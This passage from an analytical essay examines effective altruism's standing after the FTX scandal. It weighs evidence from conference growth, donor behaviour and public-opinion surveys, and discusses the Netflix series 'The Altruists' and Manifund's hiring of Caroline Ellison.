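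Robinson runs the organisation that puts on these conferences, so he has an interest in saying they are going well, but the 25% growth in CEA's programmes in 2025 supports his claim. Newcomers who had never taken notice of Bankman-Fried could account for all of that growth, so it does not show that people who left over FTX came back.

AI may explain much of the renewed interest. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, told AFP that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became one of the movement's main causes, but had since decided he was "totally wrong". He credited the movement's pioneers with getting people to take AI safety seriously. Conference attendees are likely to be sympathetic, but his change of mind suggests that AI safety, which had once made the movement seem eccentric, had become a reason to join it.

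Matt Reardon, an effective altruist organiser, wrote in March 2026 that he had lately caught "glimpses of 2022", when the movement's rise had seemed unstoppable. He remembered favourable press, large groups at leading universities and the first effective altruist candidate for Congress. But he was also starting a project to revive the movement's in-person groups and looking for a co-founder, which suggests that the groups had not yet recovered.

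Large donors kept funding the movement's causes. In West's 2023 summary, fundraisers for Effective Ventures' projects reported that a couple of major donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few were deliberately giving more to replace FTX's money, and most had changed little. West guessed that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. The fundraisers had some reason to sound optimistic, but the large sums that Coefficient Giving and METR later attracted support their account.

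These sums show that the movement's causes still attracted money despite the damage to the movement. They are weak evidence that trust had returned, because AI had become a far more urgent subject and some donors had become much richer through AI companies. Small donations and pledges would be a better test, since they depend more on what many people think and less on a few fortunes. Singer wrote of tens of thousands of people who donate or have changed careers, but many of them joined before 2022, so the total does not show whether growth in pledges resumed after the fall of 2023.

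### *The Altruists* and Caroline Ellison's new job

Public awareness of FTX was falling by the time Netflix released its drama *The Altruists* in November 2026. It had dropped three percentage points in the roughly six months between the Pulse surveys, and Rethink Priorities expected it to keep falling. A popular series could reverse this decline and, because its title refers to the movement's name, lead people to connect FTX with effective altruism. Most people had never made that connection, as the news in 2022 was mainly about cryptocurrency.

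Even a small audience for the series would matter, because only about one per cent of American adults, or just over 2.5 million people, could show that they knew of effective altruism in 2025. If the series taught that many viewers to associate the movement with fraud, they would be about as numerous as the people who already knew of it. The answers of the nine respondents who mentioned FTX in 2024 suggest what such viewers might think. In early December it was too soon to tell whether viewers would make that association or would remember only a story about two people and a cryptocurrency company.

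The dispute over Ellison's new job involved the movement more directly. Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, including some in AI safety, hired her for an administrative job in 2026. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported "considerable uproar" over the hire and printed a photograph of her leaving court during Bankman-Fried's trial. The magazine mainly complained that effective altruists' money increasingly went to other effective altruists, and Manifund's hiring of one of the fraud's perpetrators was a good example.

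There is a decent argument for hiring Ellison. She testified against Bankman-Fried, and an administrative job is very different from running a trading firm. People convicted of crimes also can't be rehabilitated if no organisation will employ them, and a movement that prides itself on ignoring appearances might reasonably want to be more willing to do so.

Manifund asks donors to trust it with their money, and Ellison had led Alameda while it spent money belonging to FTX's customers. She could have taken an administrative job almost anywhere else without reviving the scandal. Manifund's decision to hire her was kind to her but unfair to the projects that raise money through it, because they had no say and will share the bad publicity. Those affected could include AI safety researchers who only started work in 2025.

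The uproar over who did Manifund's paperwork also shows that FTX was still a sensitive subject in the movement four years after the bankruptcy, since few people would have cared otherwise.

### The officials, journalists and donors whom surveys miss

A movement can keep the public's goodwill and still lose standing with the people whose decisions affect it most. If 15 adults in a country of 1,000 had heard of effective altruism, ten of them liked it, and five of those ten turned against it because of FTX, national opinion would change by half a percentage point, too little for most surveys to detect. But the five might include a foundation's programme officer, a newspaper's technology reporter and an adviser to a senator. People in these jobs are more likely than average to have heard of both FTX and the movement because they follow the news for work.

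National surveys reach very few of the people who work in AI policy, at leading AI companies, or at the newspapers and foundations that follow them closely. If there were 50,000 such people among about 260 million American adults, a random sample of 5,600 would include only about one of them. *Pulse 2024* warned that awareness could be far higher in places such as Silicon Valley, and perhaps more than 10% at elite universities.

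Most survey respondents who approved of effective altruism had just read a few sentences about using evidence to choose charities, which is hard to object to. The surveys did not measure what an official will consider when deciding whether to take advice from an AI safety group, such as who founded it, who funds it and whether the association might be embarrassing.

In 2023, West had heard claims that people who worked in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. He may have been right about most outsiders, but one of the movement's organisers later reported that friendly organisations had explicitly declined to be publicly associated with it because of its name. Losing a partner this way may matter more than the opinions of thousands of strangers, but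 a national survey would not show it.

For this reason, a reader of *Pulse 2024* thought the most important surveys would cover particular groups, such as people in technology and policy. Rethink Priorities agreed these would be valuable and offered to run them if someone paid. It also defended polling the general public, arguing that officials cannot easily act against broad public opposition and that public beliefs tend to influence officials' own. It was also useful to know that awareness was low, because this limited the harm any rise in hostility could do.

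That is a good defence of the Pulse surveys, but AI safety organisations still lack the information they most need. In 2023 another reader asked West whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers, academics and technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who might think much worse of effective altruism than the public did. West knew of no such plans but thought the results would be useful, because people disagreed about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers and had little data to settle the argument.
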